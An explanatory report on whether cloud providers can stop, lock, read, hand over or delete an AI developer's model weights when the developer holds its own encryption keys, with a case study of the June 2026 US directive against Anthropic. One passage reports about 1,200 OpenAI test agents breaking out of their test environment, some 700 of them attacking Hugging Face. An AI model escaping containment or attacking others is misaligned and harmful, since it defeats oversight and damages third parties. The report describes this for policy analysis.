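# Customer-held encryption keys and confidential computing as limits on a cloud provider's power to seize AI model weights

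## What a cloud provider holds when it hosts an AI developer

AI developers often train and run large models on hardware rented from a cloud provider. OpenAI has used Microsoft's cloud, Azure, and Anthropic uses Amazon's, AWS. The provider owns and operates the processors, disks and network equipment, so the developer's model is held in files and memory on the provider's machines.

A government that wanted to stop a developer could therefore order the provider to suspend the customer, which would stop the machines. The provider might then be left with a working copy of the model, an unreadable copy, or no copy at all. Two techniques affect which of these happens. With customer-held encryption keys, the developer keeps its files on the provider's disks in scrambled form and controls the key that unscrambles them. With confidential computing, the model runs inside hardware that hides its memory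 from whoever operates the machine. How far either technique limits the provider depends on which files exist, how big they are and where the copies are stored.

### Weights and checkpoints

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a comparatively small program that multiplies and adds them. Training sets the weights. Anyone with the weights and the program can run the model on suitable hardware without the developer's help, so seizing a model mostly means getting its weights.

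Training takes weeks or months on thousands of chips, some of which fail. Meta's largest Llama 3 model trained for 54 days on 16,000 GPUs (the processors that do most AI computing) and hit a failure every 2.8 hours, according to *DataStates-LLM* (2026). Developers therefore save checkpoints at intervals so that they can restart a run after a failure. A checkpoint contains the weights, the state of the optimizer, the state of the random-number generator and some metadata (Mazzie, *Deep Dive Into Checkpointing*, 2026). The optimizer is the algorithm that adjusts the weights after each batch of training data, and its state often takes up most of the file.

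The sizes follow from the number of bytes per parameter. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TierCheck*, break them down for a common setup, in which the chips compute with 16-bit numbers and the optimizer is one called Adam. The working copy of the weights takes two bytes a parameter. Very small updates would vanish in rounding at that precision, so the optimizer keeps a 32-bit master copy as well. Adam also keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the recent corrections to it and one of their squares. For a model with one trillion parameters the sum comes out like this:

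| Part of the training state | Bytes per parameter | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Working weights (16-bit) | 2 | 2 TB |
| Master weights (32-bit) | 4 | 4 TB |
| Two optimizer values (32-bit each) | 8 | 8 TB |
| Everything | 14 | 14 TB |

A developer can leave out the working copy, because rounding the master copy reproduces it, and this shrinks the checkpoint to 12 TB. Leaving out the optimizer values is riskier, because training may then resume with large spikes or noisy updates, according to *LLMTailor* (2026). *LLMTailor* also puts a full checkpoint at at least seven times the size of the 16-bit model, which matches the figure of 14 bytes per parameter.

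Benchmark figures are similar. *Benchmark Suite Results* from MLCommons, the industry body that runs the MLPerf performance tests, gives a checkpoint size of 105 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model, or about 13 bytes a parameter, and 18 TB for a model of nominally one trillion parameters. The second figure would be 18 bytes a parameter, but one trillion is probably a rounded count. StorageReview's *MLPerf Storage v3.0* gives the largest model in a later round as 1.25 trillion parameters, and at that size 18 TB is 14.4 bytes a parameter.

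If anything, 2 TB is a high estimate for the weights alone. The Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to the company's *Kimi K3* model card. The download is only 1.56 TB (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), or a little over half a byte per parameter, because Moonshot stores the numbers at reduced precision.

The two terabytes of weights fit on a portable drive. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. A government that wanted to continue the training would need the full 12 to 14 TB checkpoint. One that wanted only to run the model would need just the weights, which are in every full checkpoint, though a checkpoint from the middle of a training run would yield a less finished model.

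### Where the copies sit

During training, the live state is in the memory of the accelerators, the GPUs or similar chips that do the arithmetic. An Nvidia H100, a widely used model, has 80 GB of memory, so storing 14 TB alone takes at least 175 of them. The developer therefore splits the model across many chips, and usually runs several replicas of this setup so that each can work through different data. The cluster then contains many copies of the weights, but for a model of this size, no single server's accelerators hold a complete copy, so someone who took one server would get only part of the weights.

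The next layer out is the memory and disks of the servers that house the accelerators. *Supercharging OpenAI Training with Azure Blob Storage*, by two Microsoft managers (Vallery and Devaraju, 2024), describes servers with eight H100s, 1.9 TiB of ordinary memory and 36 TiB of temporary disk each. By the arithmetic above, one such server has room for the complete weights in memory and two full checkpoints on disk, though in training it would normally save only its own slice. Checkpoints go first to local storage and then to Azure's Blob Storage, a large shared service that keeps files independently of any one machine. This kind of service is called object storage.

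The way these layers handle failures is a fair guide to how they would handle a suspension. The system that Han and colleagues built keeps recent changes in the memory of a server and of a neighbouring server, and sends complete checkpoints to remote storage less often. The local copy survives a software crash, and the neighbouring copy survives if the server fails, but only the remote copy survives if a whole rack loses power. They tested this on 16 GPUs and on models of up to 40 billion parameters, far below frontier scale, but the logic doesn't depend on size. If a provider powered down an entire cluster, every rack would fail at once, and anything that had not reached remote storage or a disk would be lost.

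Whether data on a local disk survive depends on how the machine shuts down. According to AWS's *Data persistence for Amazon EC2 instance store volumes*, data on disks attached directly to a rented machine survive a reboot, and survive a power failure once the machine restarts, but are lost if the machine is stopped or terminated, even when Amazon schedules the stop. The disk hardware encrypts everything with keys it generates itself, and AWS states that stopping the machine destroys those keys beyond recovery. An engineer who suspends a developer in the most ordinary way, by stopping its machines, therefore erases every local checkpoint. This could violate the suspension order if it also required the provider to preserve evidence.

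A sudden stop would normally lose the developer little training, perhaps between a few minutes and an hour, because the shared copy is rarely old. According to Microsoft's customer story *OpenAI transforms AI model development with Azure Blob Storage* (2025), OpenAI saves the state of a training run to Blob Storage every several minutes. For *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training* (2025), Lockwood, who works for the storage vendor VAST Data, used the company's records of 85,000 checkpoints from 40 large production runs. In one run, of a model with roughly 800 billion parameters, a checkpoint reached shared storage every 40 minutes and took a median of 3.6 minutes to copy. (Lockwood inferred the model sizes by assuming 14 bytes per parameter, so the study can't independently confirm that figure.)

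A provider would look first in object storage. All the slices of a checkpoint are stored together there, they outlast the machines that wrote them, and older checkpoints are usually kept there too. Microsoft reports that OpenAI can return to an earlier point in a run, change some settings and continue from there. This requires keeping past checkpoints.

Copies of the weights also move between data centers. OpenAI has computing clusters in several Azure regions and moves data between them with a command that makes the destination's storage fetch the file directly from the source's, without passing through OpenAI's own machines. Anthropic's main AWS cluster spans Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi, according to Semafor's *AWS' massive multi-state AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*. Every cluster that serves the finished model to users also needs a full copy of the weights, and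 any backups add more copies.

A different company may hold some of these copies. Anthropic offers its Claude models through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. Selling through a platform doesn't prove that the weights are stored in that company's data centers, but a developer that sells through three clouds and trains in more than one place probably has working copies that no single provider can reach. An order to one provider would then stop part of the service but leave the model intact elsewhere. Meta, by contrast, runs its own storage, so there is no outside provider to order for that part of its work. Meta (2026) describes storage clusters placed beside its GPUs in every AI region, with spare memory on the GPU servers caching frequently used data such as weights.

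A pause is not harmful in itself, because developers build their systems to stop and restart. Semafor also reported that Anthropic trained on part of its Amazon cluster in the evenings and paused the runs by day, when customers needed the chips. A suspended run can be resumed as long as both its files and the means to decrypt them last.

### Running the machines and reading what is on them

A provider has two kinds of power over all this equipment, and treating them as one causes a good deal of confusion about seizing models. The first is control over machines and storage as objects, which means being able to start, stop, copy, delete and reconfigure them. Cloud engineers call the interfaces for this the control plane. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* gives launching a machine and creating a storage bucket as examples, and contrasts them with the work the machine or bucket then does,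 such as running programs or reading and writing files. When a customer asks for a new machine, the control plane finds a physical server with room, connects the machine to the network, prepares a disk and issues credentials. The provider must be able to do all of this to sell cloud services.

The second kind of power is access to the contents, meaning the numbers in memory and on disk. A provider can have the first kind without the second. It can stop a machine without knowing what is running on it, and it can copy, delete or withhold a 14 TB encrypted file without being able to read it.

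Administrative control can sometimes give access to data. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, lists changes to security policy among the things an administrator can do through the control plane. If one of those policies decides who may use a decryption key, whoever can edit it may be able to read the encrypted file. Whether a provider can do this depends largely on where the key is held and who sets the rules for its use.

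### Encryption at rest, in transit and in use

Encryption turns data into ciphertext, which is unreadable without the key, a short secret string of bits. An encrypted model is as easy to copy as any other file, but nobody can use it without the key. Large organisations often keep their keys in a hardware security module, or HSM. The US standards institute NIST's entry *Hardware Security Module (HSM)* defines it as a physical device that safeguards and manages keys and does the cryptographic processing itself, so that the key need not leave the device. Cloud storage usually uses layers of keys, with one key encrypting others.

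Encryption at rest protects files on a disk, encryption in transit protects data moving over a network, and encryption in use protects data in memory while a program works on them. Cloud systems typically provide the first two and decrypt the data for processing (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, *Hardware-Enabled Security*, NIST draft, 2026). A model's weights may therefore be encrypted in object storage and while moving over the network, but unencrypted in the memory of a few hundred machines that the provider owns.

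The weights must be decrypted before a chip can use them to run the model. To produce a word of output, the chip multiplies the weights by numbers that represent the text so far, and multiplying weights scrambled by ordinary encryption would give a meaningless result.

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers and get an encrypted answer that only the holder of the key can read. In principle, a provider could use it to run a model it was unable to see. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in June 2025 that the technique was not mature enough for models at this scale, and measurements from autumn 2026 support that judgment. Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, ran GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with roughly 124 million parameters, entirely under homomorphic encryption on one H100. Even after many optimizations,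 each token (a word or piece of a word) took 544 seconds, and processing the prompt beforehand took 4,630 seconds. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, did better with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, getting a 128-token input through all its layers in 366 seconds, but a trillion-parameter model has 125 times as many weights.

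The main obstacle, more than speed, is that both systems encrypt the user's prompt but leave the weights unencrypted on the server. They do this because they are meant to protect the user from the company running the model. Fan and colleagues treat the weights as public. Encrypting the weights too would mean replacing most multiplications of an encrypted number by an unencrypted one with multiplications of two encrypted numbers, which take more computation, and nobody could serve a frontier model that way today.

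Developers can instead use special hardware called a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor whose memory is inaccessible to the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and to the machine's administrators. The weights are still decrypted for computation, but only inside the TEE. The developer can't inspect the machine in person, so it relies on attestation, a statement signed by the hardware about which software and settings are running in the TEE. The developer can have its key service check that statement before sending the key that decrypts the weights.

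## Stopping, locking, preserving, reading and handing over: what an order can ask for

An order against an AI developer could require anything from switching off some machines to erasing every copy of a model. Words like "shut down" and "seize" cover at least six separate demands, and a provider may be able to meet one but not another.

### Six demands

The definitions here assume that the government sends its order to the provider and that the developer has encrypted its stored files with a key the provider doesn't control.

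*Stopping computation* means ending the programs that train or run the model on the provider's machines. The provider can do this without a key by switching off the machines. The files remain in shared storage, and the developer can still download them.

*Locking the developer out* means refusing its requests to read, change or delete those stored files. The storage service checks permissions before acting on any request, so the provider only has to change them.

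*Preserving a copy* means keeping the stored bytes unaltered for as long as the order lasts. The provider can copy encrypted bytes without decrypting them, so it doesn't need a key for this either. But it must block deletions, including automatic clean-up of old checkpoints.

*Reading the weights* means obtaining them unencrypted. This requires both the ciphertext and the key, and the provider has only the ciphertext. The only way to do it without the key is to copy the decrypted weights from the memory of a running machine, which a TEE is meant to prevent.

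*Handing over a usable model* means delivering the unencrypted weights to a recipient, with whatever they need to run them. That includes the model's architecture (the plan of how the numbers fit together) and the program that does the arithmetic. A provider could in principle read the weights and still lack these. To continue training the model, the recipient would also need the optimizer state and the training code.

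*Destroying every copy* means leaving nothing from which anyone could recover the model. The provider doesn't need a key to erase the files it hosts, but everyone else who has a copy must erase theirs too.

| Demand | Provider's cooperation | Key | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop computation | Needed | Not needed | Machines elsewhere keep running |
| Lock the developer out | Needed | Not needed | Copies elsewhere still work |
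| Preserve a copy | Needed | Not needed | Nobody can use the copy without the key |
| Read the weights | Needed | Needed, unless someone copies them from a running machine | Depends on who controls the key |
| Hand over a usable model | Needed | Needed, with the same exception | Recipient also needs the architecture and code |
| Destroy every copy | Needed from every holder | Not needed | Nobody can verify that no copy remains |

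A government could also send its order to the developer, which has the key, the code and the passwords to its own accounts. A developer that obeys can do nearly everything in the table with little help from the provider. The provider matters most when the government expects the developer to resist, or wants to act before the developer knows about the order.

Some of these demands conflict. Stopping a machine clears its memory, which may be the only place where the provider could find unencrypted weights, and on AWS it also wipes the local disks. A government that wanted to read or preserve a model would therefore need the provider to copy it before switching anything off. Letting a training run save one last checkpoint would preserve more of the work but also give the developer more time to move a copy elsewhere.

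### Locking files the provider cannot read

A provider can lock a developer's stored files even when only the developer holds the encryption keys, because locking a file doesn't require opening it. The provider runs the storage service, so it can block requests from the developer's program to retrieve a checkpoint. Neither of them can then use that copy of the model, since the developer can't get the encrypted file and the provider can't decrypt it.

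Encryption makes the lock less precise. A provider that can't read the files may be unable to tell the weights of a banned model from those of a permitted one, or from training data, unless file names or usage records show which is which. In that case, it may have to lock the whole account.

A bigger weakness is that the provider can lock only the copies it hosts. A developer with a second copy in another cloud, or in its own building, can switch to that copy if it has enough chips there. Training needs far more chips than running the model does, so a provider that stops the machines can delay a training run for a long time even when copies of the checkpoint exist elsewhere.

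Making a second copy is quick. The 2 TB of weights in a trillion-parameter model come to 16 trillion bits, which a network link rated at 100 Gbit/s (100 billion bits a second) could carry in 160 seconds. A full 14 TB checkpoint would take just under 19 minutes. Real transfers are slower because disks and software rarely keep a link full, but even at a tenth of that speed, copying the weights would take about 27 minutes.

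So a lock works much better without warning. The legal scholar Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take down one of its models in June 2026. In 90 minutes a 100 Gbit/s link could carry 67.5 TB, enough for more than 30 copies of the weights. (Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this.)

A provider could cut the developer's network connections first, without notice. That would stop new copies from leaving, but the provider still couldn't reach a copy that the developer stored elsewhere last month. Developers routinely keep copies in several places, so many will exist before anyone considers issuing an order.

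### What an unreadable copy is worth

Suppose the provider preserves the encrypted files but the government can't get the key. The government has then taken the model away from the developer, and can bargain over giving it back, only if the provider hosts the only copy.

The files might become readable later if the developer surrenders the key in a settlement or under a court order, or if investigators find it. That chance has some value to the government, but it disappears if the developer destroys the key, and the model loses value as newer ones surpass it.

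The government also can't check what it has. Properly encrypted data look like random bits, so 2 TB of encrypted weights look like 2 TB of encrypted noise. The provider can compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and use it to prove later that this is the file it preserved. But the hash can't show that the file contained a model. A developer that expected an order could leave a decoy in storage and keep the real weights somewhere else.

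Usage records would help with this. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers could use billing and technical data, most of which they already collect, to tell whether a customer is training a large model or running one, and how much computing the job has used, without looking at the customer's data. If thousands of GPUs wrote a 14 TB file to storage every 40 minutes for two months, those files are probably checkpoints. Such evidence would be better at showing that a file came from a large training run than at showing which model it contains. To identify the model, the government would need the developer's help or some way of proving what a sealed file contains.

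### The US directive of June 12, 2026

The United States has already forced a developer to withdraw its most capable models, but the published record shows no demand on any cloud provider.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. Claude Mythos 5, the same model without some of the safeguards, was available only to a small group of customers. On June 12, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it was an "is informed" letter. Such a letter lets the department tell one company that it needs a licence for particular exports, and the requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. The letter, addressed only to Anthropic, required the company to get a licence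 before it exported or transferred either model, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world, even one of its own employees in the United States.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the order as suspending all access by foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't separate these users from other users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

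Of the six demands, stopping computation is the closest to this order, but it doesn't quite match. The department restricted who could receive or use the models but didn't tell Anthropic to switch them off. According to published accounts of the letter, American staff could apparently have kept running both models.

Mayer Brown points out that earlier US rules on exporting AI covered model weights, whereas this letter covered the model itself and remote access to it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that a control on the weights alone would have missed ordinary users, who send text to the model over the internet and get text back while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Such a control would mostly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees.

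The letter probably still covered the weights. Bloomberg published the text on June 16, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that it covered "sending or taking" the models outside the United States as well as releasing them to foreign nationals. Anthropic would therefore have needed a licence to copy the weights to a data center abroad. This legal limit on where new copies could go depended on Anthropic obeying it, since a fast link could have sent the weights abroad in 160 seconds. The letter doesn't seem to have limited copying between data centers inside the United States.

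Neither Anthropic nor these legal analyses report any demand to seize, preserve or delete the weights. Both models came back, so Anthropic evidently kept a usable copy throughout. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports from the second letter that the department lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations on June 26. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, after Anthropic trained a filter against the jailbreak that had prompted the order.

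The clouds that resold the models followed Anthropic's lead. Amazon's customers could reach Fable 5 through Bedrock, Amazon's model service, or through Anthropic's platform on AWS, according to AWS (2026). At 9:26 p.m. on June 12, about four hours after the letter arrived, AWS posted a notice that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models for all users in all regions. Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026), a log of cloud outages, reproduces the text. The cutoff may have come somewhat before or after the notice. GitHub (2026), which Microsoft owns, suspended Fable 5 in its Copilot coding assistant the same day, citing Anthropic's announcement.

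Both companies kept offering Anthropic's older models. They could be this selective because they sell each model by name and can withdraw one individually. A provider that only rents machines to a developer, and can't see what is running on them, would find it much harder to stop one model without stopping the others.

Revoking customers' access also doesn't delete the files. Nothing in Amazon's notice indicates that it erased any weights it may have held on its own servers. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Fable 5 returned first on Anthropic's own services, while the company was still working to restore it on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's platform. The delay could have come from reloading the model or just from reopening accounts, and nothing published shows which.

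Rozenshtein, citing press reports, identifies Amazon as the company that demonstrated a way around Fable's safeguards. The demonstration led the administration to ask Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model. Amazon both invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing. A developer therefore can't assume that its provider will side with it against the government, which is one reason to want keys that the provider doesn't control.

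The episode shows that a government can end public access to a model within hours if the developer complies. But it is weak evidence about the government's power over a model's files, because nobody is known to have tried to lock, read or take anything against Anthropic's will. It does not show what would have happened if Anthropic had refused and the department had turned to Amazon.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) argues that states without a frontier developer must now treat access to frontier models as something the US government can revoke, and it recommends keeping open-weight models as a hedge. An order to a US company can end a hosted service overnight, but it can't recall weights that a foreign ministry has already downloaded to its own servers.

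### What proposals for halting AI assume

Proposals for using cloud providers to halt AI rely mainly on stopping computation, which is one of the easier demands to meet. In 2024, Heim and colleagues gave providers four roles: securing AI systems against theft, keeping records of who uses computing power, verifying what customers do with it, and enforcing the rules by refusing or limiting access to computing. A provider controls the data centers, so it can keep a customer from building or deploying a system "with that provider".

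Those last three words are an admission that copies elsewhere are a problem. Heim and colleagues wanted providers to standardise and pool their reports so that a developer couldn't escape the rules by splitting its work among several providers. They also wanted other countries to adopt the scheme, because otherwise the work could move abroad.

Customer-held keys would hardly affect enforcement of this kind, since a provider can refuse to rent out machines whatever is on the disks. The keys would even help secure the weights. They matter more for verification, because checking details such as what data went into a model requires access to the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues hoped that confidential computing would eventually let customers prove such details without revealing the rest.

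Parts of the proposal are out of date. Its main case study was President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The proposal also covered companies that rent out raw computing power but not services that offer ready-made models, the route that AWS and GitHub closed in June 2026.

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) graded 35 possible interventions by how ready the technology was. Data center controls, such as switches that disable chips, got the top grade, meaning that no technological hurdle remained. Securing model weights against theft got the middle grade, for measures that still need significant effort. The list has no entry for deleting an existing model. They judged that shutting down an AI system in an emergency would be fairly straightforward if it ran only in data centers.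 If it had spread to personal computers, they were unsure whether anyone could shut it down.

Lawmakers have given less thought to stopping AI than engineers have. Perez examined 40 legal and policy instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping AI in only seven. None of the 40 fully sets out how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may restart.

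Perez proposes an emergency power to order a stop at the infrastructure level, which would presumably reach cloud providers directly. Perez also proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop an AI agent at every site where someone could halt it, because a stop in one place may leave the activity running in another. In July 2026, around 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own systems without knowing where it came from. OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents.

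Destroying every copy is harder than any of this. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights "an unsolved problem". An inspector would have to account for every copy that training had left on chips and in checkpoints. Even tamper-proof logs of the whole process wouldn't prove that every copy was gone, because someone could still extract the weights by measuring physical traces of the computation, such as a chip's power use. The developer itself might want to keep a secret copy, and could do so much more easily than an outside thief.

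Barnett has in mind proof that would satisfy a rival state, which is a demanding standard. A court dealing with a domestic company might accept less, such as sworn statements from the engineers, backed by heavy penalties for lying. That could keep a large company from openly using a model it had promised to delete, but it wouldn't reveal a copy on a drive in somebody's desk.

Encryption would reduce the problem but not solve it. If every stored copy depended on a single key, destroying that key would make them all useless. But an insider with access to a running machine's memory could already have saved the decrypted weights. Barnett therefore thinks it far safer for governments to prevent the training of catastrophically dangerous models than to try to delete them afterwards. If a developer trains one anyway, Barnett would have governments monitor what that developer runs and watch for weights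 leaving. Even this could fail if a copy got out before the monitoring began.

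## Who holds the encryption keys, and what the provider can do in each case

The six demands were set out for a developer whose key is beyond the provider's control, but many cloud customers aren't in that position. Cloud companies run key services alongside their storage, and AWS expects only a small percentage of its customers to keep their keys elsewhere. A developer can arrange its keys in at least five ways, and the same order to the provider would have a different result under each.

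### How envelope encryption works

Storage services usually encrypt in two layers. Each file is encrypted with its own data key, and a root key encrypts the data keys. Engineers call this envelope encryption because the service stores each encrypted file together with its encrypted data key.

Suppose a developer saves a 14 TB checkpoint on AWS as 14,000 files of 1 GB each. For every file, AWS does roughly the following:

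1. The storage service receives the file from the developer's program. The network connection is encrypted, but the service decrypts what arrives, so at this point it has a readable file.
2. The storage service asks AWS's Key Management Service (KMS) for a data key.
3. KMS generates a random 256-bit data key and encrypts a copy of it with the root key, inside an HSM. It returns the plain copy and the encrypted copy.
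4. The storage service encrypts the file with the plain data key, erases that key, and stores the encrypted data key beside the encrypted file.

When someone later requests the file, the storage service sends the encrypted data key back to KMS. If that person has permission to use the root key, KMS decrypts the data key and returns it to the storage service, which decrypts the file and sends it to them.

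The finished checkpoint has 14,000 data keys under one root key. Each data key is 256 bits, or 32 bytes, so together they take up 448 KB before encryption. To put the checkpoint under a new root key, the developer only has to re-encrypt those 448 KB, not the 14 TB of data. AWS lists this as one of the advantages of the method.

Anyone who has the encrypted files can read them either by having the data keys decrypted with the root key or by collecting unencrypted data keys or files while the storage service is handling them. Moving the root key out of the provider's reach does not prevent the second method.

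### Five ways to hold the root key

The table describes normal operation on AWS. "Nobody, by design" means that the HSM has no function for exporting the key.

| Arrangement | Who can use the root key | Who can extract it | Who can disable it | Does the storage service see plain files and data keys? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider-managed key | The provider's services | Nobody, by design | The provider | Yes |
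| Customer-managed key | Whoever the developer's policy allows | Nobody, by design | The developer, or the provider by refusing requests | Yes |
| Imported key | Whoever the developer's policy allows | Nobody can extract the provider's copy, but the developer has its own | The developer, or the provider by refusing requests | Yes |
| External key | The developer's key manager, at the provider's request | The developer or its contractor, if their device allows it | Either side | Yes |
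| Client-side encryption with the developer's own key | The developer | The developer, if its device allows it | The developer | No |

With a *provider-managed key*, the developer leaves key management to the provider. AWS offers two versions. It keeps "AWS owned" keys in its own accounts, and customers can't control who uses them or see a log of their use. "AWS managed" keys appear in the customer's account and their use is logged there, but the customer still has no direct control over them. In both cases the provider has the files, the key and the authority to use it, so it could decrypt a stored checkpoint without the developer's help.

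AWS recommends a *customer-managed key* to most customers. The developer writes the policy that determines who may use the key, can disable the key or schedule its deletion, and can see each use in a log. But the key is still in AWS's hardware, and AWS's software applies the policy.

For an *imported key*, the developer generates the root key and uploads a copy, encrypted so that only AWS's HSMs can decrypt it. The developer can set an expiry date for the uploaded copy or delete it at any time, and can upload it again later. AWS's *Protecting imported key material* says that customers have the only failsafe copy, because AWS doesn't promise to restore an imported key after a major failure. While AWS has the uploaded copy, it can do everything with it that it could do with a customer-managed key, and again only the key's policy limits its use.

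An *external key* never enters the provider's hardware. AWS's *External key stores* describes a root key kept in a key manager outside AWS, such as an HSM in the developer's office or a system in another company's cloud. AWS can reach it only through a proxy, a program run by the developer that can reject any request. KMS encrypts each data key with its own key, then sends the result through the proxy to the external key manager, which encrypts it again. Decryption requires both keys, so AWS can't decrypt a data key if the proxy rejects the request.

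The double encryption also prevents the developer from decrypting the data keys outside AWS, even with the external key, because the inner layer needs a key that exists only in AWS's HSMs. An external key therefore doesn't help a developer recover its files if the provider locks its account, though it does keep the provider from reading them.

An external key also leaves step 3 of the procedure almost unchanged. KMS still generates the data key and gives the storage service a plain copy. A provider ordered to collect a developer's weights could in principle keep those plain keys, or copy the files before encrypting them, for as long as the developer kept saving checkpoints. Large training runs save checkpoints often, so the provider would probably have a complete set of weights within an hour. AWS would have to change its software to do this, since the documented procedure destroys the plain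 key after use. An external key gives much stronger protection to files that are already in storage when the developer cuts off access.

*Client-side encryption* is the only one of the five in which the storage service never receives readable files. The developer's program encrypts each file before uploading it. AWS supplies free software libraries for this.

Client-side encryption libraries can use a root key in AWS's own KMS, but then the provider again has both the encrypted files and the key, so the developer needs to keep the root key elsewhere. The program that does the encrypting also usually runs on a machine rented from the same provider, with the weights and data keys in its memory. Client-side encryption protects the weights in storage but not on that machine, so developers combine it with confidential computing and release the key only after attestation.

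### Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure

The other two large providers offer a similar range. Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service encryption* describes customer-managed keys, which Google generates and customers control, and external keys, which are held in a key manager outside Google. According to Google Cloud, a customer setting up an external key by hand creates it with one of Google's partner companies, gives the customer's Google project permission to use it, and registers its address with Google. Google also offers a "coordinated" version for use with its own key management service.

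Google's Key Access Justifications feature bears directly on government orders. Each request to the outside key manager carries a code giving the reason for it, and the key manager can approve or refuse requests by code, according to *Google Cloud EKM External Key Manager*, documentation from Futurex, which makes such key managers. A developer could use this to approve requests that come from its own jobs and refuse the rest. AWS's requests instead identify the account user who triggered the request and the key involved, and the developer's proxy can filter on those.

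Both features depend on the provider labelling its requests truthfully. The key manager can't inspect Google's or Amazon's systems to check whether a request marked as routine really is. The cryptography wouldn't prevent a false label, though a court might be reluctant to order one because it would be a deliberate deception by the provider.

Azure customers can let Microsoft manage their keys, or manage their own in Key Vault or in Managed HSM, which gives each customer a separate pool of HSM capacity. These keys are in Microsoft's data centers, so the developer again controls them by policy. Microsoft announced external keys for Azure in June 2025, years after AWS and Google began offering them, as part of a package for European customers worried about foreign governments.

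### Could the provider change the policy on a key it hosts?

A developer that uses a customer-managed or imported key relies on the key's policy for protection against the provider. The policy lists who may do what with the key. According to AWS, only roles and accounts that the customer administers can use such a key, but AWS stores the policy and runs the software that enforces it.

AWS staff can replace a key's policy in at least one situation. If a customer writes a policy that gives access to only one user and then deletes that user, nobody can manage the key. AWS's *Default key policy* tells customers to then contact AWS Support, which can restore their access.

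*KMS Key Policy Privilege Escalation* (Wittig, 2024) shows how someone could take over a key through AWS Support. In its example, Alice and Bob are administrators at the same company, and Bob has written a policy that lets only him manage a key. Alice deletes Bob's user account, changes the phone number on the company's AWS account to her own, and tells AWS Support that the company has locked itself out by mistake. AWS confirms that the key has no administrator left and asks her to create a new user. It then calls the number on file, which is now Alice's, and makes the new user an administrator of the key. Wittig, who has worked with AWS since 2012, concluded that AWS shouldn't be able to reset key policies at all.

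Wittig was worried about a dishonest colleague, but the procedure is also relevant to what AWS itself can do. Its safeguards are a support ticket, a one-time password and a phone call, though AWS may have tightened them since 2024. The published descriptions cover only keys that have lost their administrators. Still, AWS must have some way to write a new policy without the consent of anyone named in the old one, and it probably works on other keys too.

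AWS mainly responds to such concerns by saying that nobody can get a root key out of its HSMs. AWS states that keys are readable only inside an HSM and only during use. There is no export function, and administrative changes to the HSMs require several employees acting together. These safeguards can all work without protecting the checkpoint. Someone with the 14,000 encrypted data keys could submit them to the HSM one by one and get back the decrypted keys, which would be enough to open every file, without the root key leaving the device.

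It therefore matters whose commands the HSM accepts. AWS's *FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2024), written for the US government's certification of the device, explains that customers can't reach the HSM directly. The HSM takes digitally signed commands from three kinds of operator: front-end servers acting for customers, internal servers acting for AWS's administrators, and authorised AWS employees. When a customer asks for a decryption, a front-end server checks the customer's permissions and then uses its own key to sign a command to the HSM, which verifies the server's signature. The inputs listed for the decryption command include the encrypted root key and the data to decrypt, but nothing signed by the customer.

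AWS's servers enforce the developer's policy outside the tamper-resistant hardware security module (HSM). If AWS changed the policy or the software that reads it, the HSM could not detect that the developer objected.

AWS would reply that its staff can't just type commands into an HSM. In *AWS re:Invent 2025*, Kazuya's automatic transcript of a talk, KMS product manager Kevin Lee described the safeguards. No operator can log in to an HSM while it is working, and only AWS's verified front-end system can send it requests. Operators can load new software only after a code review, approval by several people, and a restart that wipes the keys from memory. An accredited laboratory tests each change to the HSM's firmware, and outside auditors check that AWS follows its own procedures.

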